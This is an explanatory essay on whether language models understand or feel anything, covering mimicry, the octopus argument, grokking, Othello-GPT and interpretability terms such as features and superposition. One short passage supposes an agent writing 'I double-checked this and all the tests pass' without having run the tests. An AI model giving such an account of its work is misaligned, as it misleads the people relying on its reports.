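Suppose the model that found the algorithm had added, "I felt a thrill when the last step fell into place." The algorithm would still be excellent evidence of mathematical ability, but the sentence would be almost no evidence of a thrill. Mathematicians have written sentences like it many times, and a network that learned to predict their writing would produce one whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues, who defend talk of beliefs and reasoning in language models, concede that training plausibly gives a complete explanation of reports of experience, and one that competes with the explanation that the model is conscious.

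The philosopher Jonathan Birch, who works on animal sentience, treats mimicry and role play as a general reason to distrust behavioural signs of consciousness in chatbots. In a 2023 essay cited by Schwitzgebel and Pober, he and Kristin Andrews warn against attributing sentience too readily to systems designed to mimic human responses. Researchers who study animals look for behaviour like that of hermit crabs, which abandon a poor shell after a weaker electric shock than they will tolerate in a good one. Crabs can't have learned this from descriptions of how creatures in pain behave, but a language model could show the same pattern simply because it was trained on a huge number of such descriptions, including papers on the tests themselves. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) draws the same contrast. Behaviour is an uncertain guide to experience even in humans, as the dispute over blindsight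 shows, and imitation adds a further difficulty with language models.

Birch thinks AI systems might have a form of consciousness very unlike ours, in which case friendly talk about feelings would be poor evidence of it. A chatbot's denials are no better as evidence, because people also wrote sentences like "I am only a program and feel nothing" first, and a company can train a model to repeat them. Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner have proposed testing a system that has never been exposed to human talk about consciousness. If it began to describe experiences anyway, imitation would not explain that. The test would be very difficult to run on a language model, because someone would have to remove every mention of pain, colour and dreams from its training text and still leave enough for it to learn a language.

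"Mimics" fits these first-person sentences well, and it fits a model that writes in Hemingway's style on request, where the aim is for the reader to recognize the style. It is also useful for more ordinary sentences, such as "I double-checked this and all the tests pass," which an agent may add after writing some code. A colleague who wrote that would normally have run the tests, but a network trained on colleagues' messages may write it because such messages usually end that way. F is easy to look for here because the software around the model logs the commands it ran.

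## What it would take for a network to understand

People who agree on all the facts about the 3-SAT algorithm can still disagree about whether the Claude model that found its core understood the proof, mainly because they have different requirements for understanding. Some require contact with the things that words refer to, or with the intentions of the people who use the words. Others require an internal model that gives reliable predictions. Still others think that nobody understands a proof without consciously grasping why it works.

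People can also meet one of these demands without meeting another. Someone who catches a ball has predicted its path, usually without being able to describe it. A student may feel during a lecture that everything has become clear, then fail the exercises.

### The octopus and the coconut catapult

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation M between expressions e and the communicative intents i that people use them to convey:

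M ⊆ E × I

This relation might pair the sentence "Open the window!" with the speaker's wish that the listener open a window. Understanding the sentence means working out the wish from the words. The intent always concerns something outside language, though this can be abstract, such as a bank account or an imaginary world. A model trained only on text receives expressions without intents. Bender and Koller argue that no amount of text can make up for their absence.

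Their octopus has learned from the islanders' messages alone and has never seen a rope or a coconut. When the instructions for the catapult arrive, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because the islander it replaced often said that about ropes and nails. The woman who sent them is satisfied only because she assumes that a person wrote the reply and supplies a meaning for it. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, but the octopus can't help. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, answered "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it her question.

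Today's chatbots answer such questions sensibly. Bender and Koller had predicted that a system trained only on form, meaning the text itself, would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They thought the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, because people keep having new things to say. But it might instead learn a rule from some examples and apply it to others. Current chatbots aren't a clean test of the prediction, because most also train on pictures and on people's ratings of their answers. Bender and Koller limit their argument to form alone and accept that such additions could supply part of what is missing.

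In another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, a model trains on all the Java code on GitHub and then has to run a program. They say it can't, because code without results doesn't reveal what the code does. Colleagues pointed out that this code includes tests, with lines such as "add(37, 48) == 85". Bender and Koller reply that a learner could use these only if its developer had equipped it to recognise them. This reply is weak, because a network trained to predict the next token lowers its loss on that line by getting the sum right, with no special equipment. Ordinary text contains similar traces of what people wanted, such as a request followed by a complaint that the answer missed the point.

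*Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of “AI”* (Bender, 2026) repeats that "the meaning is not in the text" and describes communication as a joint activity. In one example, A wonders aloud whether to take an umbrella and asks if it is raining. B says yes, A concludes that B recommends the umbrella, and B answers, "I didn't say that." People settle what they mean through exchanges like this, and Bender says nobody designs machines to take part in them. Taking part in such exchanges is a stricter requirement than the 2020 paper's, because adding photographs to the training data would not meet it.

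### Four conditions

Freeborn starts from prediction instead of communication. On this account, a system S understands a property p of some target T to the extent that it meets four conditions:

1. S contains a part, M, that works as an adequate model of some aspect of T.
2. M systematically tracks p and doesn't merely memorise it.
3. Bridge principles, the stable links between a model and the world, connect the terms of M with those of T.
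4. S can use M to derive p, at least approximately.

The second condition requires M to capture a real regularity. Freeborn makes this precise by comparing lengths in bits:

L(H) + L(D | H) < L(D)

Here D is the data and H is a hypothesis about them. The hypothesis, together with whatever it leaves unexplained, must be shorter than a plain list of the data. For example, addition modulo 113 keeps only the remainder after dividing by 113, so 55 + 71 = 126 becomes 13. There are 113² = 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, and each answer takes log₂ 113 ≈ 6.8 bits, so listing all the answers takes about 87,000 bits. The sentence "Add and keep the remainder after dividing by 113" takes fewer than 400 bits and leaves nothing unexplained.

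A short rule can still be the wrong one, as when a network recognises cats by the sofas they sit on. Freeborn therefore also tests whether predictions stay the same when something irrelevant changes:

p̂(S, ω) ≈ p̂(S, π(ω))

In this formula, ω is a situation, π is a change, such as a new background, that should not affect p, and p̂ is the system's prediction. The fourth condition excludes answers that only a researcher could extract from the network afterwards.

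Freeborn deliberately leaves intentions and consciousness out of this account, and offers it as a common starting point without claiming that it captures the everyday meaning of "understanding". Freeborn also leaves language models for later work, because they raise two questions that people tend to conflate: whether a model understands language, and whether understanding language gives it an understanding of the world.

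### Sums on a circle

In one of Freeborn's cases, a small network trained on 60% of the 12,769 sums modulo 113. It soon got nearly all of these right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low until much later in training, when it rose steeply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A table of the training sums would not contain the other answers, so someone using it would have to guess about 5,100 of them, with one chance in 113 of being right each time.

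Neel Nanda and colleagues had already reverse-engineered a similar network. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, explain that this network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles. On an ordinary clock, 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°. The angles add up to 420°, a full turn plus 60°, which is 2 o'clock. With 113 numbers on the circle, each step is about 3.2°, and 55 + 71 lands on 13 without a separate step to find the remainder.

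One circle is not precise enough. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum, and 14 is so close to 13 that it scores almost as well. On a second circle, where each step is, say, 40 times as large, 14 scores badly but 30 scores well. Only 13 does well on both:

| Possible answer to 55 + 71 | First circle | Second circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
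| 14 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Nanda's network used five such circles. Freeborn analysed the new network's scores for every answer and found that a few frequencies explained most of their pattern. Circles would produce this result, whereas memorised answers would involve many frequencies.

Nanda and colleagues disabled parts of the network at different points in training and found that it memorised first, then built the circles while the memorised answers were still in place. A penalty on large weights then gradually removed the memorised answers. According to Freeborn, such a network goes on memorising indefinitely without that penalty.

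This is Freeborn's clearest case of understanding, although it is very narrow, since the network has no input for any number above 112. Applying the length test to it also takes some judgement. From the dimensions Freeborn gives, the network has roughly 400,000 weights, which take up more than a hundred times as much storage as the list of answers. It therefore passes only if L(H) measures the mechanism it learned and not the file that contains it.

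### A board the network never saw

Othello is played on a board of 64 squares. Players flip a line of their opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own, so one move can change the colour of many squares. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move from lists of moves such as "E3, D3, C5". They gave it neither the rules nor a picture of the board, yet it predicted legal moves very reliably. It did so even after they removed every game with a particular opening from the training data, which excluded about a quarter of all possible games.

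To test whether the network kept track of the board, they trained a probe, a small network that predicts the state of each square from Othello-GPT's activations. The best probes were wrong about fewer than 2% of squares, while the same method failed on an untrained network. Nanda and colleagues later found that a much simpler probe also works, provided it distinguishes the current player's discs from the opponent's instead of black from white.

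The probes showed only that the information was in the activations. Both teams then altered the activations, for example so that the probe read one disc as the other colour. After the change, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. In Li's experiments, this worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, so the network can't have memorised them.

Freeborn counts this as understanding of the board. It also bears on the octopus argument, because the network trained only on form yet acquired a model of something outside it, and Bender and Koller allow that something to be abstract. They could answer that a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas no amount of text determines what a coconut looks like, and that the lists don't express anyone's wishes. Those are good answers, but in giving the first they would concede that what a network can learn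 from form depends on how much the form reveals.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) uses the same network as evidence for the other side. It cites a later analysis that found a large collection of local rules inside the network. One rule is that if a player has just taken A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 now belong to that player. This is often right, but if B4 already belonged to the player who took A4, no disc in the row flips, and an opponent's disc on C4 stays the opponent's. Other rules have to correct the mistake. Together, the rules reconstruct the board almost perfectly, though none of them is the actual rule of the game.

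### Real but fractured

Freeborn accepts both findings and proposes the "Fractured Understanding Hypothesis", which holds that networks often do understand, but in patches that each work for some inputs, and in terms that don't match the natural ones for the subject. Training finds such patchworks more easily than a general rule. Once a patchwork predicts well enough, replacing it would reduce the loss very little, which is why the penalty on large weights mattered so much for the sums. Fractured understanding would help explain how a system can succeed at a difficult task and then fail at an easy one. Freeborn adds that much human understanding is probably piecemeal too.

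Another of Freeborn's cases shows how much the choice of terms matters. One network learned to predict Mars's position in the sky directly from the date, using observations by the astronomer Tycho Brahe. It fitted the observations and could fill in the gaps between them, but it contained nothing about an orbit. A second version had to express its predictions through an ellipse round the sun, and it arrived at an eccentricity of 0.096, close to the modern 0.093. Much of the credit belongs to Kepler, though, because Freeborn had supplied the ellipse, which was Kepler's great discovery.

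Kumar and colleagues take a harsher view of patchworks. They compare two networks that produce the same picture of a skull, each taking a pixel's position as input and giving its colour as output. Visitors to a website called Picbreeder bred the first network over many generations by choosing the images they liked. The researchers trained the second, which had the same layout but random initial weights, to copy the first one's picture. In the bred network, symmetrical patterns appear in the early layers, and changing a single weight may open the mouth or close one eye. In the trained network, the two halves of the picture match only at the output, and changing a weight smears the skull.

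The two-pixel network has a small version of this flaw, because it handles "left brighter" and "right brighter" with separate weights. If we halve the second-layer weight on h₁, the output for (0.9, 0.1) drops to 0.4, while the output for (0.1, 0.9) stays at 0.8. A network that computed the absolute difference in one step and multiplied it by a single weight would give both inputs the same output, whatever that weight was.

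Kumar and colleagues say that the trained network doesn't understand the skull's symmetry. Freeborn cites their work to support the fractured hypothesis, but one of Freeborn's cases conflicts with their claim. A network learned the shape of a ring doughnut from 262,144 separate points, and the surface it produced had exactly one hole. Freeborn credits it with understanding that property, although nothing inside the network stands for a hole. By that reasoning, the trained skull network understands symmetry, since the picture it produces is as symmetrical as the original. Freeborn's account needs a stricter condition on what happens inside M to exclude the skull network.

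The evidence that large models have this flaw is weaker. Each skull network had to produce only one picture, and Kumar and colleagues accept that training on many skulls might lead a network to represent symmetry once and reuse it. They report that GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers but got the same sum wrong with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 gets both right, but they can't tell whether it has one method for adding or several that happen to agree. They also expected fractured models to perform worst at the edge of human knowledge. The 3-SAT algorithm is hard to reconcile with that prediction, though a model that can spend millions of tokens on attempts may find a proof despite the flaw.

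### Asking about one task at a time

Beckmann and Queloz sort mechanisms into levels of understanding instead of giving a single verdict. At the lowest level, a model connects different descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, had a feature that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. When researchers fixed the feature at ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge, which showed that the feature affected the output. At the next level, a model connects such features into facts and keeps track of changes, as Othello-GPT does with its board. The highest level requires a compact mechanism for a general principle, like the circles.

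A large model can use all three levels, along with memorised text and crude shortcuts. Beckmann and Queloz therefore ask which mechanism a model uses for a given task. This is a better question than whether language models understand, but it is much harder to answer. A circuit in a network that only adds modulo 113 reveals little about how a large model handles a tax return.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, likewise rejects both the claim that these models think like humans and the claim that they understand nothing. People make the first claim because they take fluent writing as evidence of a mind, and the second because they treat next-token training or the lack of a body as proof against understanding. Lin distinguishes functional understanding, roughly the ability to use information appropriately across tasks, from human-like understanding, which involves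 a body and experience. Lin thinks current models have substantial functional understanding in limited areas and no human-like understanding.

Lin's definition is the easiest to apply because it doesn't require looking inside the model. For the same reason, it might have to include the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up every reply in a huge table. Freeborn excludes that machine because it memorises, and Beckmann and Queloz exclude it because of its mechanism.

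### Generalising and extrapolating as stand-ins

Researchers often avoid the word "understand" and argue instead about whether a network generalises or memorises, or whether it interpolates or extrapolates. Freeborn calls these arguments "proxy battles".

Generalisation is a popular test of understanding because it is easy to measure. Researchers hold back some examples and see how the network does on them. But a network can generalise and memorise at once, and networks that can memorise random labels also generalise from real ones. A network can also score well for the wrong reason. The network that relies on sofas will generalise to held-out photographs from the same collection, because it has learned a pattern in that collection.

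A network interpolates when it predicts within the range of its training data and extrapolates when it predicts beyond it. The distinction is appealing because someone who understands a subject should be able to handle unfamiliar cases. But "within the range" has several meanings. On one strict definition, a new input is inside the range only if it is a weighted average of training inputs, so each of its numbers must at least lie between the smallest and largest seen in training. If each number independently has a 98% chance of doing so, the chance that all of 100 numbers do is only 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%. A photograph has thousands of numbers, so nearly every prediction about a new one is an extrapolation by this definition. Other researchers count an input as inside if it resembles the training data in the ways that matter, which makes most successful predictions interpolations.

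The way people encode the data also matters. Gary Marcus trained a network on only even numbers to return whatever number it received, and it gave nonsense for odd ones. On a number line, 7 lies between 6 and 8, but in binary every even number ends in 0, so a final 1 would be new to the network.

Testing for generalisation or extrapolation as a stand-in for understanding can't distinguish the two skull networks. They give matching outputs for every pixel, so there are no new cases on which one could do better than the other.

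### What tests could settle

*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes the general problem that two representations can agree on every observation and still behave differently under intervention. The most informative tests are therefore interventions. To find out whether Othello-GPT has one rule for turning discs over or many local ones, researchers could train it without any game in which a move on A4 turns over discs in that row. A network with a general rule should still get the row right. For the skulls, they could teach both networks the same new expression and count the training steps. Kumar and colleagues would expect the bred network to need fewer. If it didn't, the disorder inside the trained one would matter much less.

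Bender and Koller's argument can also be partly tested. They say that a model trained on text, and separately on unlabelled photographs, could never point out the part of a picture that someone has called cute. If such a model did this reliably, they would be wrong about what it can learn.

But they might not have to conclude that it understands. In their paper, they imagine a program that learns to translate accurately from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translations to learn from. They write that this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but might instead mean that accurate translation doesn't require understanding. If someone answers every success this way, no experiment can refute their view, because they are defending a definition.

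The demand for conscious grasp combines a question of fact, whether the model that worked on 3-SAT experienced anything, with a question of definition, whether understanding requires experience. Nobody currently knows how to answer the question of fact. If the model could explain each step of the algorithm, repair a damaged version and identify which changes to the problem would make the algorithm fail, Freeborn would have good evidence of understanding. John Searle, who imagined a man answering questions in Chinese by following a rule book without knowing any Chinese, could accept all of this and still say that the model understood nothing.

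## Technical terms for what a network learns

Someone who denies that a network understands proofs can still accept that it computes a function, or that some of its activations track a property of its input. Researchers make such claims with words that sound more neutral than "understands", such as "feature", "representation" and "model". Researchers can apply some of these words with hardly any evidence, but others imply nearly as much as the everyday verbs they replace.

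### Functions and learned transformations

"Function" commits a writer to the least. Any network with fixed weights computes one, so nobody needs an experiment before saying so. For a network with three layers, the notation of Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, gives

f(x) = ϑ₃(ϑ₂(ϑ₁(x; W₁); W₂); W₃)

where each ϑ is the calculation that one layer does with its weights W. Researchers often call these steps "representations". Duede calls them "learned transformations", because the usual name can suggest that parts of the network stand for parts of the world. "Learned" adds only that training set the weights. The two-pixel network therefore computes a function but contains no learned transformation, since a person chose its weights.

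Neither term describes how the network is organised or how its intermediate values relate to cats or sentences. The two networks that draw the same skull, for example, compute the same function but are organised very differently inside.

### Features and embeddings

"Feature" has at least three uses. In statistics, a feature is a measurement that goes into a model, such as a player's height. In research on the inside of networks, it can mean either a property or the pattern of activations that tracks the property. Yetman (2025) also points out this ambiguity in *Representation in large language models*. The Golden Gate Bridge feature that researchers amplified in Claude 3 Sonnet was a pattern of activations.

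Before calling a pattern a cat feature, researchers should show that it rises and falls with the presence of cats rather than with their usual surroundings. If the training photographs mostly show cats on sofas, the test needs photographs of cats on lawns and of empty sofas. A pattern that passes this test might still have no effect on the output, because calling it a "feature" doesn't imply that later layers use it.

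An embedding is the list of numbers, or point in space, that a network assigns to an item such as a word or a picture. Mathematicians use the word more strictly, for a mapping that must send different items to different points and preserve the original structure. The hidden layer of the two-pixel network doesn't meet the first requirement because it sends every evenly lit pair, black or white, to (0, 0), though it would still count as an embedding in machine learning.

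Using the word in this looser sense requires no evidence, but readers tend to infer that nearby points have similar meanings, which does require evidence. The points may be similar in a way readers don't expect. For example, "hot" and "cold" can end up close together because they occur in the same sorts of sentences, which is a problem for someone who wants a search engine to tell them apart.

### Information, use and error

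Machine-learning researchers often call any activation a representation. Yetman quotes the philosopher William Ramsey, who thinks this makes the idea "utterly vacuous", since everything that happens between input and output then counts. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, asks for more. A pattern of activations represents a property if:

1. it carries information about the property;
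2. the system uses that information to perform its task;
3. it can be wrong about the property for a particular input.

Harding draws these conditions from the philosophy of cognitive science. Shea, for example, holds that a representation stands in some relation to the world, such as a correlation, which internal processes exploit to perform a task.

Information has a standard measure:

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

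Here Z is the property and h is the activations. H(Z) is how unpredictable the property is before we know the activations, and H(Z | h) is how unpredictable it remains once we know them. Suppose the left and right pixels are equally likely to be the brighter one, and by similar amounts. Then there is 1 bit of uncertainty about which side is brighter. The hidden layer carries that full bit of information, but the output discards it.

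In a large network, nobody can work out from the formula how much information the activations carry about a property of the input. Researchers instead train a probe to predict the property from the activations, as they did for Othello-GPT's board, and test it on new inputs. If guessing without the activations would give an average loss of 1 bit and the probe's average loss is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 0.8 bits of information about the property.

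Probes can also find things that aren't there. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found spots in its brain that predicted the emotions in the photographs, because the researchers tested a huge number of spots without correcting for chance results. If 1,000 units have nothing to do with a property and each has a 5% chance of passing a test anyway, about 50 will pass. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probing, and even experiments that alter a network, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. The obvious precaution is to repeat the analysis on an untrained network, as Kenneth Li's team did with Othello-GPT.

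To test whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers try to erase it from the activations while leaving everything else alone. For example, in the sentence "The man with the children ___ at us," a model that gives "waves" a much higher probability than "wave" seems to have registered that the subject is singular. If the two words become about equally probable after researchers erase that information, the model was using it. Harding requires the output to get worse in the expected way. If the model switched to "waved", the researchers would probably have damaged its information about tense.

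The two-pixel network shows why a separate test is necessary. Swapping h₁ and h₂ doesn't change the output for any input. The last layer uses both numbers, but not the information they carry about which side is brighter. So the hidden layer may represent the strength of the contrast, but on Harding's conditions it doesn't represent which side is brighter. Yetman makes a similar point about a street map of Toronto. The map carries information about the ink available at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink for someone who only uses it to find the way.

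Harding's measure meets the condition about error because it covers a whole range of inputs. A thermometer, for example, can be right often enough to be informative and still be wrong today. Fred Dretske's well-known definition of information rules error out. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that he thought a state carries the information that something is so only if it *is* so.

In a hypothetical example from Harding, BERT, an older language model, rejects the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and researchers suspect that it has misclassified "waltzes" as a verb. They can alter the activations so that probes classify the word as a noun, changing nothing else, and see whether the model accepts the sentence. If it does, they have found the mistake. Researchers can also induce an error by replacing a correct value with a false one, as they did with Othello-GPT's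 representation of the board and Claude 3.5 Haiku's character count.

An activation can be wrong only in relation to a task. If dust covers the left pixel, a plain wall might produce the inputs 0.1 and 0.5 and an output of 0.4. The arithmetic is correct, but the output is wrong if the task is to find edges in the room. Harding lets the researcher specify the task, so two researchers who agree about the network could still disagree about whether an activation is wrong.

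Yetman's own conditions require that the information enable robust behaviour, meaning behaviour that survives small changes in the surroundings. None of them concerns error, and the behaviour need not succeed. A man who always holds his compass the wrong way round will consistently get lost, but Yetman points out that he still has a map. Harding's condition is more useful to an engineer because it separates a network that has the wrong value from one that has the right value and uses it badly, and those faults need different repairs.

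### Packing features into directions

Researchers often look for a feature as a direction in representation space. If a is the list of activations and v is a vector of length 1 in that direction, the strength of the feature is the dot product a·v = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + …, which measures how far a extends along v.

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a change along one doesn't affect the reading along the other. But a network can fit three features into the plane by spacing their directions 120° apart. The cosine of 120° is −0.5, so each feature present lowers the readings for the other two by half its strength. A ReLU then sets negative readings to zero.

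| Features present | Reading for A | Reading for B | Reading for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, the readings are exact. When two are present, the readings are too low, and when three are present, the features cancel out completely. This arrangement, known as superposition, is therefore worthwhile only if the features rarely occur together.

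Two random directions in a space of d dimensions typically have a cosine of around 1/√d in magnitude, which shrinks as d grows. In the 3,840 dimensions of the 12-billion-weight Gemma 4, it is about 0.016, so features interfere very little and the space can hold far more than 3,840 of them.

*The Story So Far*, a popular account, explains the idea with combinations of neurons, the individual units of a network. Neurons 1 and 2 together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". The example also shows that these combinations can be ambiguous when two things appear together, since a cat on a chair and a cat next to bread both activate all three neurons.

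If networks store features like this, a single neuron will respond to several unrelated things. Many researchers concluded that they first had to untangle the activations, so they trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to describe the activations as a combination of a few features from a very long list.

### Single neurons in late 2026

One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image network, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire had helped establish such neurons as evidence for superposition, but withdrew that interpretation in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share.

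Cammarata blames the confusion partly on old network designs. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer made sense to the people who first studied it. After Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, 99–100% of that layer's neurons were easy to interpret. Cammarata also looks separately at the positive and negative sides of a neuron's activity, called "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function and another 7% have two related functions.

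Some neurons that seem to have unrelated functions developed one function from another. One that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Whether that counts as one function or three is partly subjective. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines. Cammarata admits that the 90% figure depends on such choices and warns against treating it as a precise score.

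*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), an Anthropic study published in November, avoids part of this difficulty by examining what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it. It describes a neuron in a Llama model that is active for a question about password-cracking software and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The questions are unrelated, but both times the neuron adds "John", first for the program John the Ripper and then for the evangelist. Anyone who looked only at the inputs would conclude that the neuron has no coherent meaning. Harding's condition about use suggests that this would be a mistake, since what a neuron represents depends partly on how the rest of the network uses it.

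Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a neuron could still contribute different concepts on different occasions. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly stand for concepts related to the fact, so a fact can be spread across many neurons and still be readable.

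Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested written descriptions of neurons in another Qwen model. Given only a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. This is stronger evidence than a description that merely sounds right, although distinguishing relevant passages from random ones is a fairly easy test. They also silenced the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at each step, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons have unrelated functions.

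The pseudonymous inneratom-ai (2026) soon replied in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, objecting that the figure of 92.2% came from a single model, and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed to stay within the same 2.9%. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, which fell from 37.9% to 21.5% in the Gemma 3 family. But the largest Gemma 3 still needed about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest, so explaining one of its predictions means examining many more of them.

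Other critics doubt that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says researchers understand less than 0.01% of the workings of the best models. Hilton and Cammarata could both be right, because Hilton is describing how much people have understood so far, while Cammarata is arguing about how hard the rest will be. "Hunch" also seems too dismissive now that other teams have results that support the essay. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had already reported that neurons describe a language model as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do.

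The philosopher Timo Freiesleben concluded from earlier research that networks may well learn human concepts, but that the evidence doesn't place those concepts in single units. The new findings weaken the second part of that conclusion, at least for the models in these studies. They don't show that every readable neuron holds a human concept. A neuron for "the next word is John" has a clear job, but nobody had needed a concept for it. Some of what a network learns also doesn't fit into one neuron, such as Haiku's character count, which lies on a curve that needs six dimensions.

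### Mappings, maps and models

In mathematics, "mapping" is another word for a function. In an ordinary map, the relations between the parts must also match relations in a territory. On a street map, for example, places that are close together in town are close together on the paper. Every map involves a function, since it assigns a position to each place, but the two-pixel network shows that a function need not give a map of the territory we care about.

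Let the territory be the balance between the two sides, from "left much brighter" to "right much brighter".

| Pixels (left, right) | Left minus right | Hidden layer (h₁, h₂) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.1 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0.8 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.2 |
| 0.4, 0.6 | −0.2 | (0, 0.2) | 0.2 |
| 0.1, 0.9 | −0.8 | (0, 0.8) | 0.8 |

The path along the horizontal axis from (0.8, 0) to (0, 0), and then up the vertical axis, passes the four pairs in the right order and at the right distances. From the first pair to the last it is 1.6 long, which is exactly the difference between their balances, 0.8 and −0.8. The hidden layer is therefore a map of the balance. The output arranges the pairs correctly by strength of contrast, but it isn't a map of the balance, because it puts the first and last pairs in the same place although their balances are the furthest apart. Anyone who says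 that a network contains a map should therefore say what it is a map of.

They should also show that the network uses the map. The last layer of the two-pixel network doesn't use the balance, so that map doesn't affect the output. Haiku's curve of character counts is a better example, because it keeps the counts in order and the model uses it to place line breaks.

"Model" is even more ambiguous. Computer scientists call any trained network a model, and readers may infer that it is a model *of* something, as a plastic aeroplane is. Duede argues that networks are, at least in a thin sense, because their inputs and outputs stand for things such as heights and weights. The important question is how many of a model's internal parts also stand for something. In a simple formula for house prices, the number that multiplies the floor area is the price of an extra square metre, and nearly every other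 part has a similar meaning. At the other extreme, physicists have modelled liquids with points on a two-dimensional grid that change in discrete steps. The grid reproduces the large-scale flow well, but its parts don't correspond to the liquid's molecules. Duede thinks trained networks are like the grid in this respect.

Duede discusses a network that predicts the energy involved in forming a material from its elements. Its developers reported that the first layer grouped elements roughly as the periodic table does and that later layers dealt with how elements interact, and they concluded that the network had learned essential chemistry. Duede replies that they had assumed, rather than shown, that the layers contained chemical concepts at all. Without interventions, this criticism is fair. But Duede goes too far in saying that there is no good reason to expect individual units to mean anything,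 since the neuron studies now provide one for language models. Still, as Duede also points out, different neurons could end up with these functions if the same network were trained again, so a list of neurons can hardly be read as a diagram of the world.

Kieval adds in *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation* that even a successful intervention mainly explains the network. If researchers proved that the materials network used the groups of the periodic table, they would learn something about the network. But they could not infer a new fact about chemistry from its other internal groupings without a reason to think those groupings matched real ones. Kieval suggests that scientists can provide such a reason by building established theory into a network's design. Freeborn's network for Mars, with its built-in ellipse, fits this proposal.

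It isn't obvious what a language model is a model of. In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant argues that language models represent a class of appropriate text, which their makers define, rather than directly representing the world. A network trained only on Percival Lowell's papers might model his writing very well but Mars very badly. Parts of such a network can still represent other things. Othello-GPT, for example, models lists of moves, but some of its activations represent the board.

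### Is "representation" a mental word too?

Writing "represents" instead of "sees" or "understands" may still suggest that a network has a mind. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, points out that people usually call a thinking being's representations "mental", and that many philosophers connect the mental with consciousness, for which there is little evidence in networks. Pierre Beckmann, Guillaume Köstner and Inês Hipólito reject the idea that networks encode representations of outside things, and propose a "computational phenomenology" that starts from how experience seems to the person who has it. This is a strange way to avoid mental words, because it would describe a network's mechanisms in terms of lived experience.

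Harding replies that "representation" has a thin sense in cognitive science, where it applies to a component of a system rather than to a person, and its use is justified by explaining what the system does. Yetman likewise says that a representation need not be conscious, and gives the example of a parse tree, a diagram of a sentence's grammar that a listener's brain may construct without the listener noticing. Outside science, people say that a red line on a map represents a motorway without implying that the map thinks. Harding also points out that explanations such as "the model took 'waltzes' for a verb" already assume some account of representation. Critics who reject the word must give up those explanations or find another way to state them. Floridi and Nobre count even "feature extraction" as a borrowed term, so using simpler vocabulary doesn't avoid the problem.

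Boge's own alternative is "functional concept proxy", a term for a part of a network that gives it abilities like those that concepts give people. Boge's standard for concepts is modest. A parrot called Alex could say in which respect two objects were the same or different, even for objects and colours new to the test. On the accounts Boge draws on, this is evidence that Alex had concepts of colour and shape. In Boge's view, networks still do not meet this standard, because their proxies fail in certain circumstances, in ways that reveal they are not concepts.

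The term's drawback is that "proxy" denies from the start that the network has a concept, when researchers may not yet have looked for failures that would suggest this. Human concepts sometimes fail too. But Boge wants the term partly for cases where "represents" is hard to use. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people around it, and researchers name networks that rely on misleading cues after him. Boge worries about an "actually smart Hans", a network that succeeds because it has found a real regularity for which no human has a concept. A scientist who wrote that its activations represent something would have to say what they represent. An ordinary probe would not help, because someone has to label its training examples, and nobody would know what to call them.

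## Why training on one task helps with another

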